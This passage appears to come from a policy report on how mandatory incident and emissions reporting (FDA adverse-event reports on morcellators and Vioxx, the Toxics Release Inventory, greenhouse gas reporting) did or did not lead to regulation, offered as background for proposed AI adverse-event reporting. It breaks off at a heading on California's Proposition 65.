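A power morcellator has a spinning blade that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a narrow incision. Gynaecologists used it to take out fibroids, benign growths in the uterus. If a growth that looked like a fibroid was really a cancer called uterine sarcoma, the blade could spread cancer cells through the abdomen.

FDA had known since it cleared the first morcellator in 1991 that the device could spread tissue. It considered the risk low because published estimates put the chance of a hidden sarcoma between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), an audit for Congress, found thirty articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the spread of tissue or the need to remove every fragment. One of the later studies, covering 1,091 operations at a single hospital, found hidden cancer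 at nine times the rate of one in 10,000 that doctors were quoting to patients.

Yet FDA received no report of a morcellator spreading cancer until December 2013. Doctors and hospital officials told the auditors they had not considered such cases reportable, according to Pharmacy Times' *Flawed reporting system kept FDA in the dark*. They thought the duty to report covered only devices that failed, and these morcellators had cut tissue as designed. The head of FDA's device centre said such cancers would usually lead to a report, but the agency had received none, MassDevice noted.

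The first reports arrived at about the same time as press coverage of Amy Reed, a physician and patient whose cancer had spread after the operation. She and her husband, Hooman Noorchashm, also a physician, campaigned against the device. FDA then acted quickly. In April 2014 it estimated that about one in 350 women having fibroid surgery had a hidden sarcoma, and discouraged the use of morcellators in that surgery. In November it warned against using them in most such operations and recommended that their labels carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. The recommendation was not legally binding, but every company still selling morcellators for general or gynaecological surgery adopted it.

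FDA based its estimate on nine studies, none later than 2011, so it could have done the same calculation before it received any reports. A later Columbia University study of more than 36,000 women found a similar rate, one in 370. Reports increased after the danger became public, reaching 285 by September 2016, according to Fierce Biotech's *Flaws in adverse event reporting kept power morcellators in use*, but by then they mostly confirmed what FDA had already decided. Reed's case and its publicity probably explain the timing better than the reporting law does, because the law had been in force for almost three decades without producing a single relevant report.

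### Vioxx

Doctors can easily trace the harm from an eroded mesh to the device, but they are much less likely to notice that a drug makes a common disease somewhat more common. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which FDA approved in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway. A doctor treating one of these patients for a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect the drug, and even a large number of reports could not have shown how many of the heart attacks Vioxx had caused.

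The first strong evidence came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.4% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Since the trial had no placebo group, the data could not rule that out, and the label did not describe the finding until April 2002.

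A second trial, APPROVe, settled the matter, although Merck had designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This time the comparison group took a placebo. Of 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, before FDA had ordered any action.

### Missing, hidden and late reports

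Most adverse reactions to drugs are never reported to a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions found by other means, such as a search of patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the figure was 85%. Analysts could correct for this shortfall more easily if it were constant, but the mesh and morcellator reports suggest that it shrinks whenever a drug is in the news.

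FDA kept many device reports out of public view through its "alternative summary reporting" programme, which let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems. These summaries did not appear in the public version of MAUDE. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News showed that the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while companies had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary programme. FDA closed the programme that year and released millions of reports dating back to 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

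Within days of Jewett's article, the FDA warned surgeons about staplers, and in 2021 it moved staplers for internal use from class I, its lowest risk class, to class II, with new testing and labelling requirements. The timing suggests that officials, who had held the reports for years, acted faster once outsiders knew what the reports contained, though they may already have been preparing to act. A duty to report to an agency may therefore achieve less than a duty to publish, even when the agency has all the power it needs.

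Many reports that do arrive are late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports that FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Companies sent 71% within the thirty days the law allows. They sent about 600,000 late, two-thirds of them after more than six months, and the late reports included 1,004 deaths. BMJ Group's press release on the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a total of more than 1.2 million, but this includes about 685,000 reports with missing or invalid dates, many of which may have been on time.

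Reports were late most often for high-risk devices, where delays matter most. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so FDA could remove much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The study could not establish why the reports were late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

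In March 2026 FDA began replacing its separate databases with a single one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The agency had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases, enough to risk overload. The new system has replaced FAERS and publishes drug reports in near real time instead of quarterly. FDA planned to add device reports by the end of May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old device database in July.

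The change makes the reports easier to use but no more complete. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that companies' duties to report remain the same, but that lawyers and advocacy groups will find it easier to search the data and compare products. That may put more pressure on manufacturers, and it may also lead more people to mistake a count of reports for a rate of harm.

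### An agency that can already act

Congress required companies to report adverse events to FDA and gave the agency authority over those companies. Once a signal in the reports has led officials to better evidence, they can order a label change or a study, reclassify a device, or withdraw approval without a vote in Congress. The adverse event reporting that Bommasani and colleagues recommend for AI would work similarly only where an agency already had comparable powers.

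FDA got those powers after particular products harmed people, not because of what the reports contained. The 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, and the 1976 device law followed the Dalkon Shield. After the first Vioxx trial, FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug's approval but still could not order Merck to change the label, and the two sides spent months negotiating the wording. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress allowed FDA to order label changes and to require new studies of drugs already on sale.

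The 2007 law lists adverse event reports among the new safety information that can justify such an order. It also accounts for how little these reports can prove. FDA may require a company to study a suspected risk only after deciding that the reports and the agency's other monitoring data cannot answer the question, and may require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not be enough.

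## The Toxics Release Inventory and the 1990 Clean Air Act, 1986 to 1990

### From Bhopal to a public register

Congress designed the Toxics Release Inventory for the public from the start. Factories report how much of each listed chemical they release, and EPA must put the figures in a database that anyone can search. By contrast, FDA for years kept many reports from drug and device companies out of public view.

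The inventory began as a response to a disaster in December 1984, when a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas that killed more than 2,500 people. Nine months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 150 people for medical treatment. *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996) reports that local officials in both places did not know what was in the air or how to protect residents. Congress was then renewing the Superfund law on toxic waste sites, and it added the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 despite heavy opposition from industry and President Reagan's EPA.

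Much of that Act deals with accidents, requiring local emergency plans, inventories of stored chemicals and immediate notice of spills. Section 313, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, covers the quantities of chemicals factories release in routine operation, which were unrelated to the Bhopal accident. The model for Section 313 came from the states, more than thirty of which had already passed laws on hazardous chemicals. The first federal list of reportable substances combined the lists of Maryland and New Jersey.

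*Danger Downwind* (Poje, Dean and Burke, 1989), a report for the National Wildlife Federation, reports that manufacturers had to file if they had at least ten full-time employees and handled any of 308 chemicals or 20 chemical groups above a reporting threshold. For 1987, the first year, the threshold was 75,000 pounds for a chemical the factory made or processed and 10,000 pounds for one it used in any other way. The 75,000-pound threshold fell to 50,000 pounds the next year and 25,000 after that. Power plants, waste incinerators, tank farms, federal weapons sites and small businesses such as dry cleaners did not have to report.

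For each chemical, a factory reports how many pounds it released to air, water and land, injected into underground wells, or sent elsewhere for treatment. It reports air emissions from stacks separately from "fugitive" emissions, such as leaks from valves. The law does not require factories to measure any of this, so most of the figures are estimates, often made by subtraction. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent and calculates that 80,000 pounds left in its products and 15,000 pounds left as waste. It can then report that the other 5,000 pounds evaporated. If its products really contained 81,600 pounds, only 3,400 pounds evaporated, so a 2% error in one figure made the emissions estimate almost 50% too high.

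No earlier federal law had required facilities to report their releases of each chemical to air, water and land together. Companies could withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but Wolf reports that only 28 of more than 19,000 facilities tried to in the first year. Congress also intended the reports to help agencies write regulations, and some companies expected the reports to lead to stricter rules. An environmental official at Johnson Wax predicted that the public would react to the figures and that more regulation would follow.

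### Seven pollutants in twenty years

EPA already had the power to regulate toxic air pollutants. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required it to list pollutants that could cause death or serious illness and to limit each one to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". In twenty years the agency listed eight and set standards for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances.

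Garrett and Winner's *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992) gives two main reasons why EPA listed very few toxic pollutants. The first is that many observers believed toxic emissions mostly affected workers and others exposed at close range, whom the workplace safety agency already protected. The second reason was legal. EPA could not identify a safe dose for most substances that cause cancer, and some environmental groups argued that only zero emissions would give an ample margin of safety, a limit that would have closed whole industries. Listing a pollutant therefore committed EPA to a standard that would either shut factories or invite a lawsuit.

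In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not require zero emissions. EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health. It could then consider cost and technology when setting an extra margin of safety. But the court did not say how much risk was acceptable, so EPA still faced the decision it had been avoiding, and better emissions data would not have settled it.

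### The first figures

Factories sent in their first reports in the summer of 1988, and EPA had a computer summary by February 1989. On 22 March, Representative Mickey Leland of Texas called a press conference about it. Leland (1989) said that industry was releasing 2.4 billion pounds of toxic substances into the air each year, far more than earlier estimates. He announced a bill that would make factories use the best available technology. A House subcommittee published the same total, and a U.S. Congress report the following month showed that factories around New York City emitted more than those in 36 states.

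The National Wildlife Federation published *Danger Downwind* on the day of Leland's press conference. Poje and colleagues ranked the states by emissions, with Texas and Louisiana at the top, and compared those emissions with EPA's short list of regulated pollutants. Of the 25 chemicals that factories emitted in the largest amounts, EPA had regulated only benzene. The report urged Congress to regulate all the important pollutants, including those on the section 313 list, and to require the best control technology within five years.

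On 12 April, EPA released its own totals, which put air emissions at 2.7 billion pounds from 17,500 reporting facilities (EPA 1989). This was higher than Leland's figure, probably because the agency was still entering forms when Leland's was compiled. "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act," said William Reilly, EPA's administrator, and he promised that President George H. W. Bush's administration would propose one.

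Reilly also warned that the reports could not show how much of a chemical anyone had breathed. He expected only a few factories to pose an urgent danger. The water figures in the same announcement show how adding up pounds can mislead. Factories had reported releasing 9.7 billion pounds of chemicals to water, but 95% of that was sodium sulfate, which EPA had just decided was not harmful enough to stay on the list. The next year's total for water was 0.36 billion pounds, according to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990).

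The 2.7-billion-pound figure remained in use until the law passed. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites it to show that toxic air pollution was widespread. The summary's estimates of the harm are much less certain, at 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year in one paragraph and 300 to 1,500 in the next. Such estimates require data on exposure and toxicity that the inventory did not contain. In February 1987, more than a year before the first inventory reports were due, an EPA study cited by Poje and colleagues attributed over 2,000 cancer cases a year to just twenty air pollutants. The inventory added the volume of emissions and the names and locations of the factories responsible.

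### What the 1990 amendments required

President Bush signed the amendments on 15 November 1990. They wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute, replacing EPA's slow process for choosing them. The main duties apply to "major sources", plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined. EPA groups these plants by type of operation, such as petroleum refining, and sets a standard for each group.

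EPA must base the standards on what technology can do, requiring the greatest reduction it judges achievable after taking cost into account. The law also sets a minimum for existing plants, which is the average performance of the best 12% in their category. In a category of fifty plants, that is the average of the best six. If those six remove 99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 94% and 93% of a pollutant, every existing plant in the category must remove at least 96%. A new plant must match the best similar plant already operating.

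Even this wording led to a dispute. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under Section 112*, a 1994 law-journal comment, explains that a rival reading would have set the minimum at the 88th percentile of plants instead of the 94th. In the example, the minimum would then be roughly the 93% achieved by the weakest of the six.

Congress kept the old health test but postponed it. EPA must examine the remaining risk eight years after setting a technology standard. If emissions still leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, the agency must write a further standard that protects health with an ample margin of safety.

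Congress also required EPA to finish standards for 40 categories within two years, a quarter of all categories within four, half within seven and the rest by November 2000. If EPA missed a deadline by eighteen months, plants in the category had to apply for individual permits with equivalent limits. Lawyers called this provision "the hammer" because neither companies nor state officials wanted to work out thousands of limits one by one.

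### What came from the inventory

The clearest link between the reporting law and the 1990 standards is the list of pollutants. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) traces the list to 224 substances that a Senate committee selected in 1987 from three sources: the reporting law's section 313 list, a federal list of contaminants at toxic waste sites, and a database of pollutants that states and cities already controlled. EPA then removed substances with low toxicity and low exposure, and added several from its own screening studies.

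This documents the committee's use of the reporting law's list of substances, but not of any data companies reported. The committee had published its selection seven months before the first forms were due, with an earlier bill described in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Clean Air Standards Attainment Act of 1987* (1987). So substances that Maryland and New Jersey had chosen for disclosure became candidates for federal emission limits before anyone knew how much of them American factories released.

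Congress borrowed from the 1986 Act again when it wrote new rules to prevent chemical accidents. It told EPA to start from the Act's list of extremely hazardous substances and to include methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal. Here the disaster helped cause both the disclosure law and the later rules, although the disclosure law saved EPA from having to compile a list from scratch.

Under the 1990 amendments, a plant that cut its toxic emissions by 90% before EPA proposed a standard could get six extra years to comply. Congress measured the cut against emissions in 1987, probably partly because that was the first year for which plants had reported their emissions to the inventory.

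The inventory was of little use in setting the standards themselves. To calculate the average of the best 12%, EPA had to know how well each plant controlled a particular operation. The inventory gave a whole factory's annual pounds of each chemical, so a low figure could mean excellent equipment or low output. EPA said in 1989 that it was using the data to rank sources and categories, a modest use. When it later listed the categories, it drew on many kinds of emissions data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

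Power plants did not have to report to the early inventory, and Congress also treated them more leniently in the 1990 amendments, telling EPA to study their toxic emissions before deciding whether to regulate them. The same amendments required power plants to make expensive cuts in the emissions that cause acid rain, which is a more likely reason for the delay than their exemption from reporting.

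### Would Congress have acted anyway?

Congress was trying to fix the air toxics programme before it saw any inventory data. The Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* index for 1987 lists a separate bill on hazardous air pollutants as well as the committee's broader one. The idea of technology standards did not come from the inventory either. Wichers and colleagues point out that EPA settled a lawsuit in 1976 by agreeing to set such standards for 65 toxic water pollutants, and that Congress wrote the arrangement into the water pollution law the following year. Legislators wanted to do the same for air because section 112 had failed.

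Acid rain was the main obstacle to any clean air bill. Cutting sulfur dioxide from power plants would raise electricity bills and threaten mines that produced high-sulfur coal, and EPA Journal (1991) describes a congressional stalemate that lasted for years. The 1988 election changed this by replacing Reagan, who had offered no clean air bill, with Bush, who had promised one in his campaign. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

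Bush announced his plan on 12 June 1989, exactly two months after EPA released the inventory totals. The White House (1989) called it the fulfilment of "a major campaign commitment" and put acid rain first among three threats, with toxic emissions last. Environmentalists told the Los Angeles Times that the plan did not go far enough on toxic pollutants (*Bush Calls for 50% Acid Rain Cut by 2000*). However, *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) records that the plan already covered 191 of these pollutants, set technology standards and used the thresholds of 10 and 25 tons.

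The Senate took its air toxics provisions from another bill. In January 1990 Bush threatened to veto the Senate's package because of its cost, and Mitchell spent February privately negotiating a cheaper version with the administration. The Senate passed its bill 89 to 11 in April, and the House passed its version 401 to 21 in May. In *Statement Signing Bill Amending Clean Air Act*, issued when he signed the final law, Bush (1990) credited his proposal with breaking a "13-year legislative logjam".

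The 1990 law also ordered power plants to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by about half, even though the inventory did not cover sulfur dioxide. This rough comparison suggests that strict rules did not depend on the inventory. With a president who wanted a bill and a Senate leader who could get one through, Congress would probably have passed some kind of air toxics law without it.

The inventory may still have made that law broader. Garrett and Winner, relying on the Senate committee's 1989 report, conclude that the first data showed the true extent of toxic emissions and increased public pressure to regulate them. The national total was in the billions, with large contributions from most states, which made it hard to believe that the problem was confined to workplaces and a few neighbourhoods. Hager (1989) reported in Congressional Quarterly that by June 1989 industry witnesses at a House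 hearing on Leland's bill agreed that the existing rules were flawed, although they called his remedy too extreme.

The data would have had most influence in the spring of 1989, while the administration was writing its plan, and Reilly's statement in April is the best evidence that they influenced it. That evidence is not conclusive, because he had a strong reason to quote an alarming figure to support a bill his administration had already promised. The record supports the modest claim that the inventory supplied part of the pollutant list and strengthened the case for a wide programme, while the failure of the old law determined the programme's design and the 1988 election determined its timing.

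### Late standards

EPA listed 174 categories in July 1992, eight months late. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under Section 112* (1994) notes that when EPA published its schedule in December 1993, the first deadline on it had already passed. Meanwhile, companies' reported emissions were falling, for reasons researchers still dispute.

*Air Toxics* (Hardenbergh 2002), a study for Congress, found that 56 categories still had no final standard in May 2002, when the last hammer provision was due to take effect. About 84,000 facilities would have needed individual limits. Businesses estimated that working out these limits would cost $10,000 to $50,000 per facility, or up to $4.2 billion in total, while EPA was spending $17 million a year on the standards. The agency gave the facilities two more years to file most of the paperwork, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued.

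Even so, EPA had completed standards for 87 categories by July 2002, far more than the old programme had achieved in twenty years. It had more trouble with the reviews of remaining risk. EPA missed the 2001 deadline for the first resulting standard, which covered coke ovens, and its scientific advisers questioned whether it had the data to do the analysis. In 1990 Congress had put off the question of acceptable risk, which left EPA to answer it with much the same uncertainty as before.

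The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA has issued standards for more than 230 categories. The list of pollutants has barely changed. The agency has removed four substances and added one, the solvent 1-bromopropane, in 2022. In 2025 Congress repealed a rule that had kept certain large sources under the stricter standards even after their emissions fell below the threshold. In 2026 EPA repealed a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, and the Senate voted against taking up a resolution to overturn the repeal.

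## Whether pollution reporting cut pollution, 1990 to 2026

### The case for publicity

American factories' reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) reports falls of more than half in 22 states. Carol Browner, who ran EPA under President Clinton, called the Toxics Release Inventory "quite simply one of the most effective means we have" of protecting people's health. On this reading, companies cut their releases without being required to, because the public could see their figures.

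It is hard to test whether the reporting law cut pollution, because nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987 and researchers cannot compare what factories did before and after the law. Releases may also have been affected by a recession, new state laws and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, which gave large emitters reason to expect binding limits. Researchers have instead studied who reacted to the figures and whether the companies under the most pressure made the largest cuts.

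Investors reacted the day EPA opened the company figures to the public in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, after adjustment for market movements. Companies with several Superfund waste sites, which investors already knew were polluters, lost less, so investors probably learned something new from the figures.

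In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most when their pollution figures came out later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. This is better evidence of changed conduct than a one-day price movement. But companies with bad figures may have had more cheap cuts available and more to fear from new rules, so some of them might have cut emissions without the publicity.

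The investors may have sold because they expected regulation rather than because they disliked polluters. President Bush had announced his clean air plan a week before the company figures came out, so investors could use the figures to guess which companies the new law would cost most. Harrison and Antweiler (1999), in *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, point out that the share-price studies cannot separate these two motives. If investors mainly feared regulation, publicity worked partly because a rule was coming.

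Pressure from investors did not always reduce waste. Khanna and colleagues found in 1998 that investors marked down chemical companies whose reported pollution worsened from year to year. The companies then released less at their own sites but sent more away for disposal, and their total waste did not fall.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 EPA tried to build on the inventory with a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They received public recognition and faced no penalty if they fell short. Reported releases of the 17 chemicals had halved by 1994, a year early.

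But EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so the total included three years of reductions that companies made before the programme existed. It also included cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, so companies had to phase them out anyway under an international treaty and the 1990 amendments. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran left those two out in a 2006 study, in several of the main industries she found no reduction from joining the programme.

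Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon judged the programme more favourably in 1999, crediting it with real cuts by chemical companies. But they also found that the prospect of new air toxics rules, and of liability for waste sites, was among the strongest influences on releases of the 17 chemicals. Companies that sold directly to consumers were more likely to join, which suggests that reputation also mattered. Still, a company that expects a binding limit in a few years has a good reason to volunteer now, especially if early cuts could earn it extra time to comply, as they could under the 1990 amendments.

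### Oil refineries

Bui studied refineries because crude oil makes up more than 90% of what they process, which leaves them little scope to replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Their reported toxic air emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, although they were producing more fuel. Bui matched the reports to confidential Census records and found that refineries used more benzene, toluene, xylene and sulfuric acid in 1992 than in 1987 but reported releasing less of them. This suggests that the plants had become better at containing these chemicals.

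Publicity probably played a secondary role in reducing the toxic pollution that refineries reported. Bui concludes that disclosure may have contributed, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries with high toxic air emissions also had high emissions of common pollutants, such as the vapours that form smog, which regulators had limited for years. The more a refinery spent on controlling those common pollutants, the less toxic pollution it reported. This is partly because some toxic chemicals, such as benzene and toluene, are among the vapours that form smog. A tighter seal on a storage tank, fitted to meet a smog rule, also holds back toxic chemicals that no rule mentions.

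Bui also found a statistical weakness in the share-price studies. EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, and shares in one industry tend to move together. If oil-price news lowers the shares of fifty refiners that day, an analyst who treats them as fifty independent cases will wrongly find strong evidence that investors reacted to the inventory. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant losses among petroleum companies. A result from one industry cannot overturn Hamilton's result for the whole market, but Bui's correction suggests that the evidence in the earlier studies was weaker than it appeared.

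Refineries polluted less for their size in states that had set numerical goals for reducing the chemicals in the inventory. Bui infers that the reports worked mainly because state and local governments used them to regulate more strictly. If she is right, the inventory was a first step towards stricter rules at the state level, though not at the federal level. The evidence is fairly thin, because Bui classified the states by the policies they had in 1999, after the period in which she measured emissions. Some states may have set goals because their industries were already getting cleaner.

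### What governments did with the data

Other comparisons between states also suggest that governments played a large role. Harrison and Antweiler describe a 1997 study by O'Toole and colleagues in which strict state regulation was one of the two best predictors of falls in the 33/50 chemicals, while state programmes to spread information made no significant difference. Decker found in 1999 that factories with larger reported releases were inspected more often, but he could not rule out that inspectors had already been watching those factories before the inventory existed.

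Residents of every state could get the federal figures, but some state governments also analysed them and published the results. In a 2010 article, *Information Disclosure Policy*, Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp linked this extra work to lower health risks from the emissions. Totals in pounds are a poor guide to danger, as the sodium sulfate figures had shown, and few residents or legislators can convert them into risks themselves.

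Canada started a similar inventory in 1993, which provides a second test. Harrison and Antweiler analysed six years of reports from about 2,300 facilities. Releases at the facilities' own sites fell by 30%, but nearly all of the fall came from an 85% drop in releases to rivers, lakes and the sea. Releases to air rose by 13%, to land by 34% and into underground wells by 77%. The facilities also sent more waste elsewhere, mostly to landfills.

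Harrison and Antweiler attribute most of the Canadian reduction to traditional regulation. The cause of the growth in buried and exported waste is unclear, because either regulation or angry neighbours could lead a factory to put its waste where fewer people would notice. If neighbours were responsible, the inventory changed how factories behaved, but the change moved part of the risk to other towns and later generations.

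### Reductions on paper

All of these studies rely on companies' own figures, mostly estimates, and EPA checked only about 3% of the American reports each year. When the agency looked into the reasons for early reductions in 1991, two of the three most common were lower production and new estimation methods. Natan and Miller (1998) found that more than half of the reported reduction in production waste came from changes on paper, such as moving a waste stream into a category that companies did not have to report. Harrison and Antweiler, who reported both findings, reasoned that a dishonest company would gain little from faking a decline because it could report low figures from the first year. An honest company that replaced a crude estimate with a measurement could still report a decline when its pollution had not fallen.

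Reported releases can fall much more than actual releases even if every report is accurate, because the reporting threshold depends on how much of a chemical a factory uses, not how much it releases. In a hypothetical case, the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and ten factories each use 10,500 pounds of a solvent and release 40% of it. The next year, five of them cut their use to 9,900 pounds, still releasing 40%, and the other five change nothing. The first five no longer have to report, so reported releases fall by half, from 42,000 pounds to 21,000, while actual releases fall by about 3%, to 40,800.

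| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that must report | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Reported releases (pounds) | 42,000 | 21,000 | −50% |
| Actual releases (pounds) | 42,000 | 40,800 | −3% |

The five factories that trimmed their use still release 3,960 pounds each, but the inventory no longer includes them. An analyst who counts a missing report as zero would conclude that releases had halved. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) used Massachusetts data to estimate that the reporting threshold could account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline. Most of the decline would remain even after that correction. The threshold is a greater problem for studies that compare factories with one another, because the factories with the largest apparent reductions may be those whose use fell just below it.

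Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared reported emissions with readings from EPA's air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). When reported emissions fell sharply, the concentrations at the monitors did not always fall by a similar amount. A mismatch at one site proves little, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses that do not report.

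They therefore added a test that auditors use to find invented numbers. In many large sets of real measurements, about 30% of the figures begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with the digit 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not. Guesswork, rounding or deliberate falsehood could each explain the mismatch, but in any case the companies' figures for those chemicals probably were not careful measurements.

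### Greenhouse gases and leakage

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began collecting data in 2010, allows a better comparison. Facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year must report to EPA, which publishes the figures online. The Department of Energy had already collected data on power plants of all sizes, but few people saw it. Researchers can therefore track plants above and below the threshold from before the program started, which nobody could do for toxic releases.

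*Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) summarises a study by Muller, Lavender Yang and Pierre Jinghong Liang, who found that after 2010, plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to plants that did not. The cut was 10% at plants that belonged to listed companies, and 14% where the owner was in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The larger cuts at these plants suggest that investors influenced the response, as the pattern in the mine-safety records also did. In both cases, the government already held the information.

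Some of the same companies owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold. At their smaller plants, which did not report, emission rates rose by 25% to 60%. Muller interprets this as leakage and takes it as a sign that companies found disclosure costly, since they would not otherwise have moved production to those plants.

The percentages overstate the leakage relative to the benefit because the plants differ greatly in size. At constant output, a 7% cut in the emission rate saves 70,000 tons a year at a plant that emits a million tons, while a 60% increase adds 9,000 tons at a plant that emits 15,000. The leakage may be a more serious problem for the 7% estimate. If the comparison group included small plants whose emissions rose because of the programme, part of the gap between the groups reflects that rise rather than a cut at the reporting plants. Natural gas also became much cheaper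 in these years, which may have affected large and small plants differently. Muller recommends that lawmakers make the reporting duty as broad as possible, which would leave companies fewer places to move their emissions.

### Governments that stop collecting

A register can support later rules only while the government keeps collecting the data. In December 2006, to save companies paperwork, EPA let many more factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory on a short form that names a chemical but gives no quantities. Factories could previously use the form only if they produced no more than 500 pounds of waste containing the chemical in a year. For most chemicals, EPA raised this limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be released to the environment. Congressional auditors estimated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop reporting quantities altogether. The missing figures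 were a tiny share of the national total, but they could be the only data for people who lived near one of those plants. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old limit in a spending law in March 2009.

The greenhouse gas programme has weaker legal protection than the toxics inventory. Congress wrote the inventory into a statute, with its own list of chemicals and thresholds, whereas the greenhouse gas programme began with a brief instruction in a spending law for 2008. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitter. According to ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, the agency says the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Muller's results are evidence against that claim, but they come from only one study of one industry.

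EPA treated the remaining category, oil and gas, differently, proposing to drop reporting for local gas distribution and suspend the other reports until 2034. Congress had used these reports in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which charged oil and gas facilities for methane above a set level and calculated the charge from their reported emissions. This is an unusually strong form of documented use, because the charge could not operate without the disclosed data. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034, the same year the proposed suspension would end.

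Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep its greenhouse gas reporting programme. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) shows, from documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that they privately lobbied to weaken the programme's methane rules. A revision under President Biden had changed how companies must calculate methane emissions. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported figures would rise four to ten times, while another put the increase at about 16%. An analyst told a trade group that the revision would be a "major PR headache".

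In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the delay applied to about 8,200 emitters and that EPA expected to finish repealing the reporting duty before the new deadline. Environmental groups challenged the delay in a federal appeals court in April (Bloomberg Government, *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay*, 2026). But the repeal was still only a proposal on 13 October, according to *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026). EPA was also withdrawing binding limits. In September it had repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and proposed to repeal the rest, according to an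 EPA fact sheet (2026).

States and a university research centre have begun to fill part of the gap. Six states, including California, New York and Illinois, require greenhouse gas reports or are phasing them in, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*. EPA also failed two years in a row to release its annual estimate of total national emissions, which is separate from the facility reports. *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory* (Lyon, 2026) describes how the research centre produced a substitute. The centre can estimate national emissions but cannot require companies to report theirs.

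## California's Proposition 65: warnings, lawsuits and reformulated products, 1986 to 2026

### From a list to a lawsuit

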